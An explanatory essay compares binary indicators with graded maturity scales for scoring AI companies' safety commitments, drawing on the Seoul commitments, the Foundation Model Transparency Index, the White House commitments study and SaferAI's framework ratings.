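# Yes/No Indicators and Graded Maturity Scales in Scoring AI Companies' Safety Commitments

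## What is being scored, and the two ways of scoring it

Several outside groups score AI companies on their safety promises. The main set of promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which companies made voluntarily at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Some groups ask yes/no questions about each company, while others rate each practice on a graded scale from absent to exemplary.

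The same companies can look very different under the two approaches. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, counted twelve companies that had published a safety framework, the document the Seoul signatories agreed to write. All twelve get a yes for having published one. When SaferAI graded the frameworks against 65 criteria, the median score was 18% (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

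Part of that gap comes from the criteria rather than the format. SaferAI based its criteria on how industries such as nuclear power and aviation manage risk, and Stelling and colleagues describe the result as an aspirational benchmark. If the same 65 criteria were turned into yes/no questions, many of the answers would probably be no, so the two figures don't show that grading is harsher than asking yes or no. Twelve companies can have kept their promise to publish even though the typical framework scores 18%, and a reader who sees only one of these figures will get a one-sided picture.

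### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, and the official version is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations signed at the start, and TechRepublic's news report *AI Seoul Summit* gives their home countries. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. On 7 February 2025, days before the follow-up summit in Paris, the UK government added four more, bringing the total to twenty. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) names them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

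The policy archive AGORA (2024) keeps a copy of the full text under the same title. The signatories undertake to develop their most capable models responsibly and to demonstrate this "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" in time for the summit in France, which took place in February 2025. Eight numbered commitments follow, under three outcomes. In short form:

Outcome 1, managing risk

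- I. Assess the risks of frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- II. Set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and check whether a model has crossed them.
- III. Explain how the company will find and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds.
- IV. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model at all.
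- V. Keep investing in the ability to do all of the above.

Outcome 2, accountability

- VI. Adhere to I–V, with internal governance, assigned roles and enough resources.

Outcome 3, transparency

- VII. Tell the public how the company is carrying out I–VI, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Share more detail privately with trusted bodies such as the home government.
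- VIII. Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The text also contains an unnumbered list of current best practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection of unreleased model weights, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and video. A scorer has to decide whether these count as part of the companies' promises. They are easy to overlook because most attention has gone to the frameworks.

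The wording of the commitments affects scoring in two ways. First, it leaves companies some discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments, and commitment VII has its own exemption for sensitive information. Second, the commitments call for different kinds of evidence. Commitments II, III, IV and VIII largely require companies to set out or explain something, so anyone with the published framework can start checking them. Commitments V and VI concern money, staff and internal discipline, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company says.

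### Who has published

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the latest count, covers every public version of every company's framework up to July 2026 and finds the same twelve publishers as SaferAI: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Five had published a framework before 2025, three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) before the Seoul summit. The other seven published in February 2025, mostly in the days around the Paris deadline. Zhu dates Nvidia's document 17 February, after the Paris summit, and lists xAI's first two versions as drafts. xAI's final version came in August.

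Six signatories have published nothing that anyone counts as a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published an "on-device AI Safety Framework". *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, puts these two in a separate category from both the companies that have published frameworks and the six that haven't.

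### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

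Most safety frameworks are built around a conditional promise. The company names a dangerous capability, commits to testing its models for it, and states what it will do if a model has it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is a fairly clear example. A model reaches its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with basic technical training, in creating a known threat. OpenAI does not deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. The higher "Critical" threshold covers models that could, for instance, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

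METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks the documents down into nine elements:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- deployment mitigations
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- testing that draws out a model's full capabilities
- the timing and frequency of tests
- accountability
- a procedure for updates

Of the nine, only deployment mitigations, accountability and the update procedure appear in all twelve frameworks. Capability thresholds appear in nine of the frameworks. Commitment II calls for thresholds, but the Seoul text lets companies define them by things other than capabilities, such as estimates of risk.

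Frameworks have also acquired some legal weight. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must maintain one and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish one, and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. That depends partly on how firmly the company worded its framework, which a scorer also has to judge.

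### The two formats

A binary indicator is a question about a company, such as "Has the company published a safety framework?", that the scorer answers with 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford research centre launched in 2023, consists entirely of such questions.

Every binary indicator needs a cut-off, the least evidence that turns a 0 into a 1. If any document with "safety framework" in its title is enough, Samsung gets a 1 and the number of publishers rises to thirteen. If the document has to address severe risks from the company's most capable models, METR's reading is the natural one and Samsung gets a 0. Both cut-offs are defensible, but the scorer has to choose one and write it down because the finished table will show only the digit.

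A maturity scale is an ordered set of levels, from absent to exemplary, on which the scorer places a practice or a document. Each item to be graded is a criterion, and each level has a level description, which specifies the evidence needed to earn it. One of SaferAI's criteria is that a framework should define the maximum the company is willing to accept for every type of risk, which might be a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. SaferAI's scale has seven levels. A framework gets 0% if it never addresses the subject, 25% if it addresses it partially, with sparse detail, and 100% if it addresses it to the highest possible standard.

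METR and SaferAI applied the two formats to roughly the same subject. METR described the frameworks without scoring them, but its table of elements is in effect a set of yes/no answers, and it marks accountability as present in all twelve documents. SaferAI graded risk governance, which covers decision-making roles, internal oversight, audits and transparency, and the median score was 20%. The two categories don't match exactly, so the comparison is rough, but every company had written something about oversight and most hadn't written much.

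### The steps of a scorecard

Scorers follow much the same steps with either format. They choose the items and the companies, gather evidence, assign scores, give the companies some way to respond, and add up the scores. The format most directly affects how scores are assigned, but decisions at the other steps can change the result just as much, and it is easy to mistake their effects for effects of the format.

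The median score depends on which companies are graded. SaferAI graded only the twelve that had published a framework, which excluded Mistral, a Seoul signatory that had published none. If the six signatories without a framework were counted as zeros, the median would fall from 18% to 13.5%. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, chose nine companies for its twice-yearly report card, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), based on model strength, continued investment and region. Mistral was among them and came last.

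The two groups also differ on what counts as evidence. SaferAI read the frameworks but excluded research papers and model cards (the documents that accompany a model's release), reasoning that these may record something a company did once and that large companies publish more of them. The Future of Life Institute used public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine returned. A company with good safety practices but a thin framework would tend to score better under the institute's approach.

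At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four dimensions, another scored the fourth, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The Future of Life Institute gave its evidence to seven outside experts, who assigned letter grades from A+ to F. Letter grades are also a graded format, but the experts gave one grade to each broad domain, such as risk assessment, while SaferAI's researchers scored each criterion separately.

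Companies can give input at different stages of scoring. The Transparency Index has let them contest draft scores, which works well with yes/no questions because a company can point to the document that should have earned it a 1. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies before grading begins, which lets them supply facts that aren't public.

To calculate an overall score, SaferAI gives each criterion a weight and counts the four dimensions equally. The Future of Life Institute sets no weights within a domain and lets each expert decide what matters most. It averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the domain grades to get the overall score.

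### Three hard cases

The choice of format matters mainly when a company does something between exactly what it promised and nothing at all, since either format would give full marks or zero at those extremes. There are three kinds of in-between case, which scorers tend to confuse with one another.

A company may keep a promise in part. Under commitment IV, a company that can't bring a model's risks below the threshold should neither develop nor deploy the model. METR found that the frameworks from Amazon, Naver and xAI included conditions for halting deployment but not development, while those from Magic and Nvidia covered only development. A scorer with a single yes/no question about commitment IV has to decide whether to give these five companies, out of twelve, a yes or a no.

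A policy can also be vague even when nothing is missing from it. The version of xAI's framework that METR quotes outlines thresholds, metrics and procedures "that xAI may utilize" to manage risk, so xAI could use none of them and still comply with that sentence. Wording that leaves a company free not to act is called discretionary language. It can appear in the original commitment as well as in the company's policy. Under commitment I, a company assesses risks during training "as appropriate", so it is hard to say what would break that part of the commitment.

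Finally, a document can exist, cover the subject and use firm language, and still be poor. xAI's December 2025 framework, as quoted by Zhu, set "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as a condition for deploying a model. MASK is a benchmark that tests whether a model lies when pressured to. The condition is specific, and anyone who can run the benchmark can check it, but a model that lied 49% of the time would meet it.

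## How yes/no indicators are built and scored

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, not whether they keep their promises, but researchers have since used much the same method to assess companies' promises to the White House. A yes/no scorecard of the Seoul commitments would look similar to that later study.

### Writing the indicators

Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, on which companies build chatbots and other products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) divides transparency about these models into 100 indicators in three domains. Thirty-two indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 33 cover the model itself, and 35 cover its distribution and use. A typical indicator is whether the company discloses the size of its model. The team scored ten companies,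 each on one flagship model. Meta came first with 54 points out of 100, and the average was 37.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept the three domains, now with 34, 30 and 36 indicators, but rewrote most of the questions and made several of them stricter. Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and, for the first time, an example of a sufficient disclosure. IBM clearly used the examples, since almost all of its answers follow their format, and it scored 95, the highest total in any edition. It still had to supply the content of its answers, such as the $10 million it gave as the cost of building its model.

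A company gets the point for the indicator "Compute hardware for final training run" if it discloses "the amount and type of hardware" for the main hardware it used to build the model. In 2024 Meta reported 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which covers both. In 2025, for a newer model, it reported 7.38 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. This gives the type but not the amount, since roughly that total could come from 10,000 chips running for a month or 5,000 running for two. The answer is therefore 0 under the definition as written, the same as if Meta had disclosed nothing about its hardware.

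AI21 Labs also became less precise about the hardware it used. In 2024 it listed 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 Google TPU chips. In 2025 it reported only about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them Nvidia's. Wan and colleagues note that its score didn't change, presumably because a rounded total still counts as disclosing the amount.

### From evidence to total

In 2023 the team used only information the companies had made public by 15 September, and followed a fixed search procedure for every indicator. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed about 85% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. They recorded the source and a written justification for each of the index's 1,000 scores, so readers can check each one.

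Each company then received its 100 draft scores, with sources and justifications, and had two weeks to contest them. All ten replied. Eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points. Bommasani and colleagues usually kept the original score. But the complaints often showed that a company had misunderstood a definition, and the team then improved the wording.

The reply stage mattered much more in 2025. Companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 disclosures each, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Part of the difference is that in 2023 companies could cite only information they had already published, while since 2024 they have been able to include new information in reports they write for the index. This suits a project meant to get companies to disclose more. Someone scoring promises would have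 to decide whether a company can earn a point by keeping a promise after it sees its draft score.

The reports also make the index depend on companies' cooperation. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before. The team itself wrote reports for six companies that did not submit one, including Anthropic and xAI.

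Each indicator a company meets adds one point to the total, with no weighting, so subjects with more indicators have more influence on the score. The 2025 edition has twelve indicators on how companies acquire data and three on accountability, a category that includes whistleblower protection and outside or internal review before release. Data acquisition can therefore contribute four times as many points as accountability.

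### The case for 0 and 1

Bommasani and colleagues gave three reasons for binary scoring in 2023. It makes the decision simpler, because the scorer only has to decide what separates a 0 from a 1. A narrow criterion leaves less room for subjective judgement. And because each indicator is so narrow, two indicators are less likely to measure the same thing.

The arguments about subjectivity and overlap mostly support using narrow questions, and graded criteria can be narrow too. Yes/no indicators also require judgement. Somebody decided that a company must disclose both the type and the amount of its hardware to earn the point, and Meta would have earned it in 2025 if the cut-off had been slightly lower.

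 The real gain is consistency, which matters in a public ranking. A written cut-off commits the scorers to treating Meta and AI21 Labs alike.

The team also conceded that binary scoring limits how much each indicator can express and may leave out valuable information that a more complex scheme would capture. For example, a reader who sees only Meta's 0 for hardware will not learn that Meta named the chip and gave the hours of use.

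### The graded rubric that came before

Four of the researchers who wrote the index had used a graded scale only four months earlier. In June 2023, a day after the European Parliament adopted its draft of the EU AI Act, they graded ten foundation model providers against it in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023).

The researchers found 22 requirements for AI model providers in the EU's draft rules and kept the 12 that they could assess from public information. Each provider got 0 to 4 points per requirement, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors scored everything separately, and the whole team then discussed the scores and merged them. Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reported that the highest total was 36, for BLOOM, an open model hosted by Hugging Face, and the lowest were 7 for Anthropic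 and 5 for the German company Aleph Alpha.

The team chose 12 requirements and left out ten, including a few of the most substantive, so the totals understate how hard it would have been to comply with the whole draft. Any outside scorecard, binary or graded, is biased in this way towards things that companies tend to write down in public.

The team's scoring sheet, *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance*, has two different methods of awarding points. For data sources, it uses four yes/no questions and adds up the points. A provider gets one point for even a very generic description such as "Internet data", one for describing the stages of training, one for giving the sizes of the different sources, and one for naming specific sources such as Wikipedia or Reddit.

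Data governance is scored differently. A provider that doesn't discuss it gets 0, and one that mentions it vaguely gets 1. A score of 2 or 3 requires "some grounded discussion or specific protocols" on whether the data are suitable or biased. The scorer has to judge how good the discussion is, and the sheet has no rule for choosing between a 2 and a 3.

Moving from a 0-to-4 scale to 0-or-1 scoring changed the index less than it might appear, because at least one of the old criteria was already binary in effect. The change did remove the kind of judgement that the data governance criterion required.

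### The format applied to promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the method, previously used to score disclosure, to companies' promises. Klyman and Bommasani were also on this team. The White House had obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

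The commitments didn't specify what would count as keeping them, so the team split the text into 30 verbatim excerpts and made each one a yes/no indicator. In one sentence of the seventh commitment, for instance, companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Each of these four promises became a separate indicator.

Quoting the text has an obvious advantage, which is that a company can't complain that it never promised the thing in question. But an excerpt like "advancing privacy" has no cut-off. The team had to write separate criteria for every indicator, and it developed them during the scoring, as disagreements between the scorers came up. Some indicators also carry a note. Here is one of them, with a disclosure that the team scored:

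- **Indicator:** Report limitations (commitment six, public reporting)
- **Promise:** the company's public reports will cover "significant limitations in performance" that bear on what the model is suitable for
- **Note:** "Limitations must be specific to the model and not to AI generally."
- **Disclosure:** Adobe keeps a public list of the known limitations of Firefly, its image generator.
- **Score:** 1

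Without the note, a company could earn the point with a general warning that AI systems make mistakes. OpenAI, which had the highest total in the study, scored 0 on this indicator.

Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators took 480 decisions. Two team members made each decision separately, supporting it with a source and a quotation, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. The team accepted only material that the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected the main documents by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more.

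The average score was about 53%. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators (83%) and Apple satisfied four (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the closing date for evidence. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership was the main way to earn the indicator for joining a forum that shares information about risks, but one indicator adds only about three percentage points, so this explains little of the gap.

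The averages for the eight commitments vary far more than the overall figure would suggest:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 50% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 17% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
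| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Part of the 92% score for watermarking comes from companies that have no audio or image models but received those points anyway. Commitments with more indicators also carry more weight in the overall average. Public reporting has seven indicators and third-party reporting has two, only because the White House text describes public reporting in more detail. If the eight commitments counted equally, the overall average would fall to 48%, and Microsoft would move ahead of Google into third place.

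### What a 0 means

A 1 in this study means that the team found public documents from the company that were sufficient to show it had done what the excerpt describes. A 0 means that the team either found nothing relevant or judged what it found insufficient.

Adobe has 19 zeros. For ten of them, the team reported finding no relevant evidence, and for the other nine it explained why the evidence fell short. For example, Adobe carries out internal red-teaming of Firefly, but it was unclear which risks the exercise covered. It also does research on fairness in AI, which the team didn't count as safety research. In the table of scores, these cases get the same zero as the protection of model weights, about which the company has said nothing.

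A 0 can also mean that a document exists but the scorers missed it. The 2025 transparency index provides some evidence of how often this happens. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat the search for the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the humans had found on eight. Not every find would have changed a score, but the numbers are large enough to justify some caution about a "nothing found" from a single search.

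A 0 does not mean that the company broke its promise. Except in the sixth commitment, on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of what they did, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may be keeping their commitments without showing it. They still think it fair to judge by public evidence, because the commitments were so prominent and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

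The difference matters most for model-weight security. Eleven of the 16 companies said too little to earn a point on any of its three indicators, and the 17% average amounts to eight points out of a possible 48. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9%, which doesn't fit the individual scores.) A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences in public, since the description could help an attacker. But companies can evidently say something on the subject, because each indicator was met by at least one company. Anthropic disclosed that it has a programme against insider threats, and Microsoft and OpenAI both described a secure environment and access controls. The 17% is a reasonable measure of how much outsiders can confirm, but not of how well companies guard their models. A yes/no scorecard of Seoul commitments V and VI, on investment and internal governance, would have the same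 problem.

### Adding small questions together

Wang and colleagues accept the common criticism that yes/no indicators are "potentially reductive", but reply that many small items can be added up into a more complex score. They add that anyone who prefers different criteria can use the published evidence to rescore the companies.

Red-teaming has three yes/no indicators (internal exercises, external exercises, and coverage of all the listed risks), so a company can score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% on it. The three indicators together form a four-level scale, although scorers only answer yes or no to each one.

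The levels don't work like those of a maturity scale, though. Amazon and Cohere both score 33% for red-teaming, Amazon for internal exercises and Cohere for external ones. The subtotal treats the two as equivalent without anyone on the team having to argue that they are. Scores also reflect only the differences that a question covers. A company that has two employees test a model for a week and one that has fifty specialists test it for a year could both earn the point for internal red-teaming. Separating them would require a question about the size or length of the exercise, with its own cut-off.

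Readers can recover some of the detail lost in yes/no scores by rescoring companies from the published evidence. If a reader gave Adobe half a point for each of the nine indicators where the team found something but judged it insufficient, Adobe's total would rise from 11 to 15.5 out of 30, or from 37% to 52%.

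## How graded maturity scales are built and scored

Giving Adobe half a point for an insufficient disclosure turns a yes/no indicator into a three-level scale. Raters then have to decide what earns half a point and what earns a full point. Software engineers dealt with this problem decades before anyone rated AI companies, and their best-known solution is stricter than the one SaferAI adopted.

### Where maturity scales come from

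Technology managers have used maturity models since the 1980s, and the idea has predecessors from the 1960s, according to Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*. Probably the most influential is the Capability Maturity Model for software, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published in 1991. The US Department of Defense had wanted a way to judge the companies that wrote its software. The model puts a company on one of five levels:

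1. Initial: people improvise, and success depends on who happens to be on the project.
2. Repeatable: the company plans and tracks its projects well enough to repeat earlier successes.
3. Defined: the whole company follows a documented standard process.
4. Managed: the company measures its process and the quality of its products.
5. Optimising: the company uses those measurements to keep improving.

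Every level above the first has its own list of practices. A company reaches a level only if it meets everything on that level's list and on the lists below it. This is called the staged rule. Project planning belongs to level 2 and defect prevention to level 5, so a company that excelled at preventing defects but didn't plan its projects would stay at level 1. The reasoning is that advanced practices don't last without the basic ones. A team with no plan will probably drop its defect analysis when a deadline gets close.

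The ISO/IEC standards for process assessment, which date from the 1990s, combine levels with partial credit. An assessor rates each attribute of a process as not achieved (up to 15%), partially achieved (over 15% to 50%), largely achieved (over 50% to 85%) or fully achieved (over 85%). To reach a given level, a process must at least largely achieve the attributes of that level and fully achieve those of every lower level.

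### A maturity model for AI risk management

Dotan and colleagues based their AI maturity model on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The model has 60 statements across nine topics. One statement, for example, is that the company regularly evaluates and documents security problems in its AI systems. The scorer rates each statement from 1 to 5.

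The rating depends on three things. Coverage is how much of the relevant NIST guidance the company's activities address. Robustness is whether the activities are regular, systematic, properly staffed and funded, and able to adapt to change. Input diversity is how wide a range of people the company consults, inside and outside. The scorer judges each of these as low, medium or high, worth one, two or three points, and the sum determines the rating:

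| Points | Rating |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 |

A company with high coverage and high robustness that consults almost nobody has seven points and gets a 3. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so this scoring does not follow the staged rule, but only a company that is high on all three can get a 5.

Dotan and colleagues deliberately avoided a fixed order of stages. Microsoft's maturity model for responsible AI has one, and it places support from senior management at the last stage. That may be true of large corporations, but in a small company the founder usually pushes for responsible practices, so support from the top comes first. Other models start with written policy and move on to implementation. One start-up worried that its lack of formal policies would overshadow the work it was already doing.

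Their scoring sheet also addresses two problems in the White House study. Scorers can mark a statement as not applicable, whereas that study gave companies without audio or image models the watermarking points anyway. Scorers must also record whether they found no evidence of a practice or found evidence that the company doesn't follow it, because scoring both as 0 hides the difference.

The weak point is consistency between scorers. Dotan and colleagues expect different scorers to reach very different results with the current guidelines, and they call the subjectivity of scoring "a feature, not a bug". Subjective scoring is reasonable for a company that wants to examine its own practices and plan improvements, but it's a serious drawback in a public ranking, where a company could fall below a rival just because its scorer was stricter.

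### SaferAI's first ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, covering three dimensions: whether a company identifies the relevant risks, decides how much risk is acceptable and turns that into thresholds, and has measures to keep the risk down. The scale ran from 0 (non-existent risk management) to 5 (strong risk management).

SaferAI rated six companies, and none came close to a 5. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reports that Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak". xAI got 0. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that this was because xAI had published barely anything about risk management. A 0 on a graded scale can therefore be as ambiguous as a 0 on a yes/no indicator. SaferAI defined 0 to mean that the practices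 didn't exist, but it had observed only that xAI hadn't described any.

Anthropic's 2.2 also indicates that SaferAI was combining scores and not assigning stages, since a staged model puts a company on a whole level.

The companies were weakest overall in risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. SaferAI left internal governance out of these ratings because governance influences everything else a company does, so scoring it separately might count the same strength twice. It planned to add governance in a future version, and governance now makes up a quarter of the total.

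### The later method

The later ratings by Stelling and colleagues use 65 criteria in four dimensions. Risk identification covers known risks, unknown risks and how a risk could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers risk tolerance and the thresholds based on it. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and the fourth dimension is risk governance. The later ratings are based only on the safety frameworks, while the 2024 ratings also used research papers and model documentation.

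The four dimensions count equally, but the individual criteria have very different weights. A framework's coverage of the main risks in the research literature counts for 5% of the total, while a company's promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings counts for less than 0.2%. SaferAI set the weights according to its own view of what matters for managing risk.

Each criterion has a checklist of what the framework should contain. The main points for evaluation frequency are that the company should repeat its tests regularly, tie their frequency to both time and the computing power used in training, and justify the frequency it chose. Anthropic received 100% on this criterion, the only 100% among the 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies).

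SaferAI then places the framework on one of seven levels. The same general level descriptions apply to all 65 criteria. The table summarizes them, with examples from the criterion on external audits, where the companies' scores cover every level except the highest.

| Score | Level description | Example: external audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned at all | Nvidia: no reference to audits |
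| 10% | Barely acknowledged, with almost no detail | Google DeepMind: might involve outside experts |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with sparse detail | Cohere: independent penetration tests (simulated attacks on its systems) and outside red-teaming |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps | OpenAI: outside checks of security and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework |
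| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps | Anthropic: roughly annual outside reviews, limited to whether it followed its procedures |
| 90% | Addressed excellently and in comprehensive detail | G42: annual external audits of compliance, plus outside advice on assessments |
| 100% | Fulfilled to the highest possible standard | No company |

The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Stelling and colleagues explain that it takes more precision to tell absence from minimal presence than to tell two middling efforts apart, which accounts for the 10% level. They give no separate reason for the equally narrow step between 90% and 100%, but this omission hardly matters so far because only one score has reached 100%.

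There is a gap between the checklists and the levels. In most cases no rule states how many items on the checklist a framework must satisfy to get 50% and not 25%, so the scorer has to weigh up the items and then choose the description that fits best. The upper descriptions also refer to how complete and robust the "implementation" appears. SaferAI read only the frameworks, so in practice its scorers were judging how thorough a written plan looked. (They also marked down wording like "may consider", and they didn't assess whether a process would work well.)

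Some criteria offer two routes to full marks, and a company gets the higher of the two scores. For security measures, a company can either describe them precisely and show that they are sufficient, or set up a strong process for outsiders to verify them. This seems fair, because a company that lets independent experts inspect its security has less need to describe it in public. SaferAI's scoring table includes the outside verification option in two places, security measures and safeguards against misuse. It made no difference in either, because no company scored higher on outside verification than by the other route.

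The two researchers who checked the initial scores revised them until few disagreements remained. The team also wrote more than 100,000 words explaining its reasons, with quotations and suggestions for improvement, so readers can follow an individual score from start to finish.

### From quotation to number

To meet SaferAI's basic criterion on risk tolerance, a company doesn't need numbers. A scenario it is determined to prevent would be enough.

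Amazon never mentions a risk tolerance in its framework, but it does name capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". For biological, chemical and similar weapons, a model meets the threshold if it gives a non-expert enough help, beyond what other public sources and tools provide, to reliably produce and deploy one. SaferAI's scorer decided that this implied a tolerance without stating one, and gave Amazon 25%. The scorer advised Amazon to state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

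Two neighbouring criteria ask for the tolerance in numbers, first partly and then fully. Amazon got 0% on both. Its scores were then combined as follows:

- **Defining a tolerance:** 25%, 0% and 0% count equally, which gives 8%.
- **Setting a tolerance:** the 8% has a weight of 80%. The other 20% is for the process of choosing the tolerance, where Amazon got 0%. The result is 7%.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** the 7% has a weight of 35%, and Amazon's 22% for turning a tolerance into thresholds has a weight of 65%. The result is 16%.
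- **Overall score:** the 16% is averaged with 11% for risk identification, 23% for risk treatment and 21% for risk governance, which gives 18%.

If Amazon had received 75% on the first criterion instead of 25%, its overall score would have risen by only about 1.2 percentage points. A single disputed judgement has little effect on the total, but consistently generous or strict scoring could change it substantially.

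Not all the published subtotals match the scores they are calculated from. Naver's published subtotal for risk indicators (signs that a model is becoming more dangerous) is 15%, but its three scores and their weights give 4.5%. Correcting this would lower Naver's total by about half a point, too little to change the overall results.

### Averages instead of stages

The three criteria on defining a tolerance progress from stating it in words, to stating it partly in numbers, to stating it entirely in numbers. A staged rule would require a company to meet them in that order. If SaferAI had used the ISO/IEC requirement that a company "largely" achieve a step, meaning more than 50%, only Meta would have reached the first step, and no company would have reached the second. The other eleven companies would have tied at the bottom, whereas averaging spreads them between 3% and 20%.

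SaferAI limits partial credit in its criterion on proving that security measures are sufficient, which is the closest its ratings come to a staged rule. A company can earn some credit for having a process to gather proof, but it can't score above 50% without providing the proof itself, or at least evidence with confidence levels. Amazon got 50% for using mathematical methods to verify some of its security components.

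Averaging lets a company earn credit for an advanced arrangement while lacking a basic one. Naver received 90% for giving its board, or the board's risk management committee, the final decision on risk, but 0% for security measures, which its framework doesn't describe. The board criterion alone accounts for more than a fifth of Naver's overall score. Under a staged model, Naver would probably have received no credit for the committee until it had described some security measures for the committee to oversee.

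Still, it isn't clear that a staged rule would work better here. Someone would have to decide which practices come first, and the field is too young for much agreement on that. The objection to Microsoft's model also applies, because a reasonable order for one company may be wrong for another. A staged rule would also put nearly every company on the bottom level, so readers would learn very little from the ratings about how the companies differ.

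### Results and the peer ceiling

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24% and Meta with 21%. Cohere was last with 8%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on discovering risks that nobody has identified yet, and none scored more than 10%. But ten scored at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

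SaferAI also calculated the total a company would reach if it matched the best score any company earned on each criterion. That total is 54%, three times the median company's score.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
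| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

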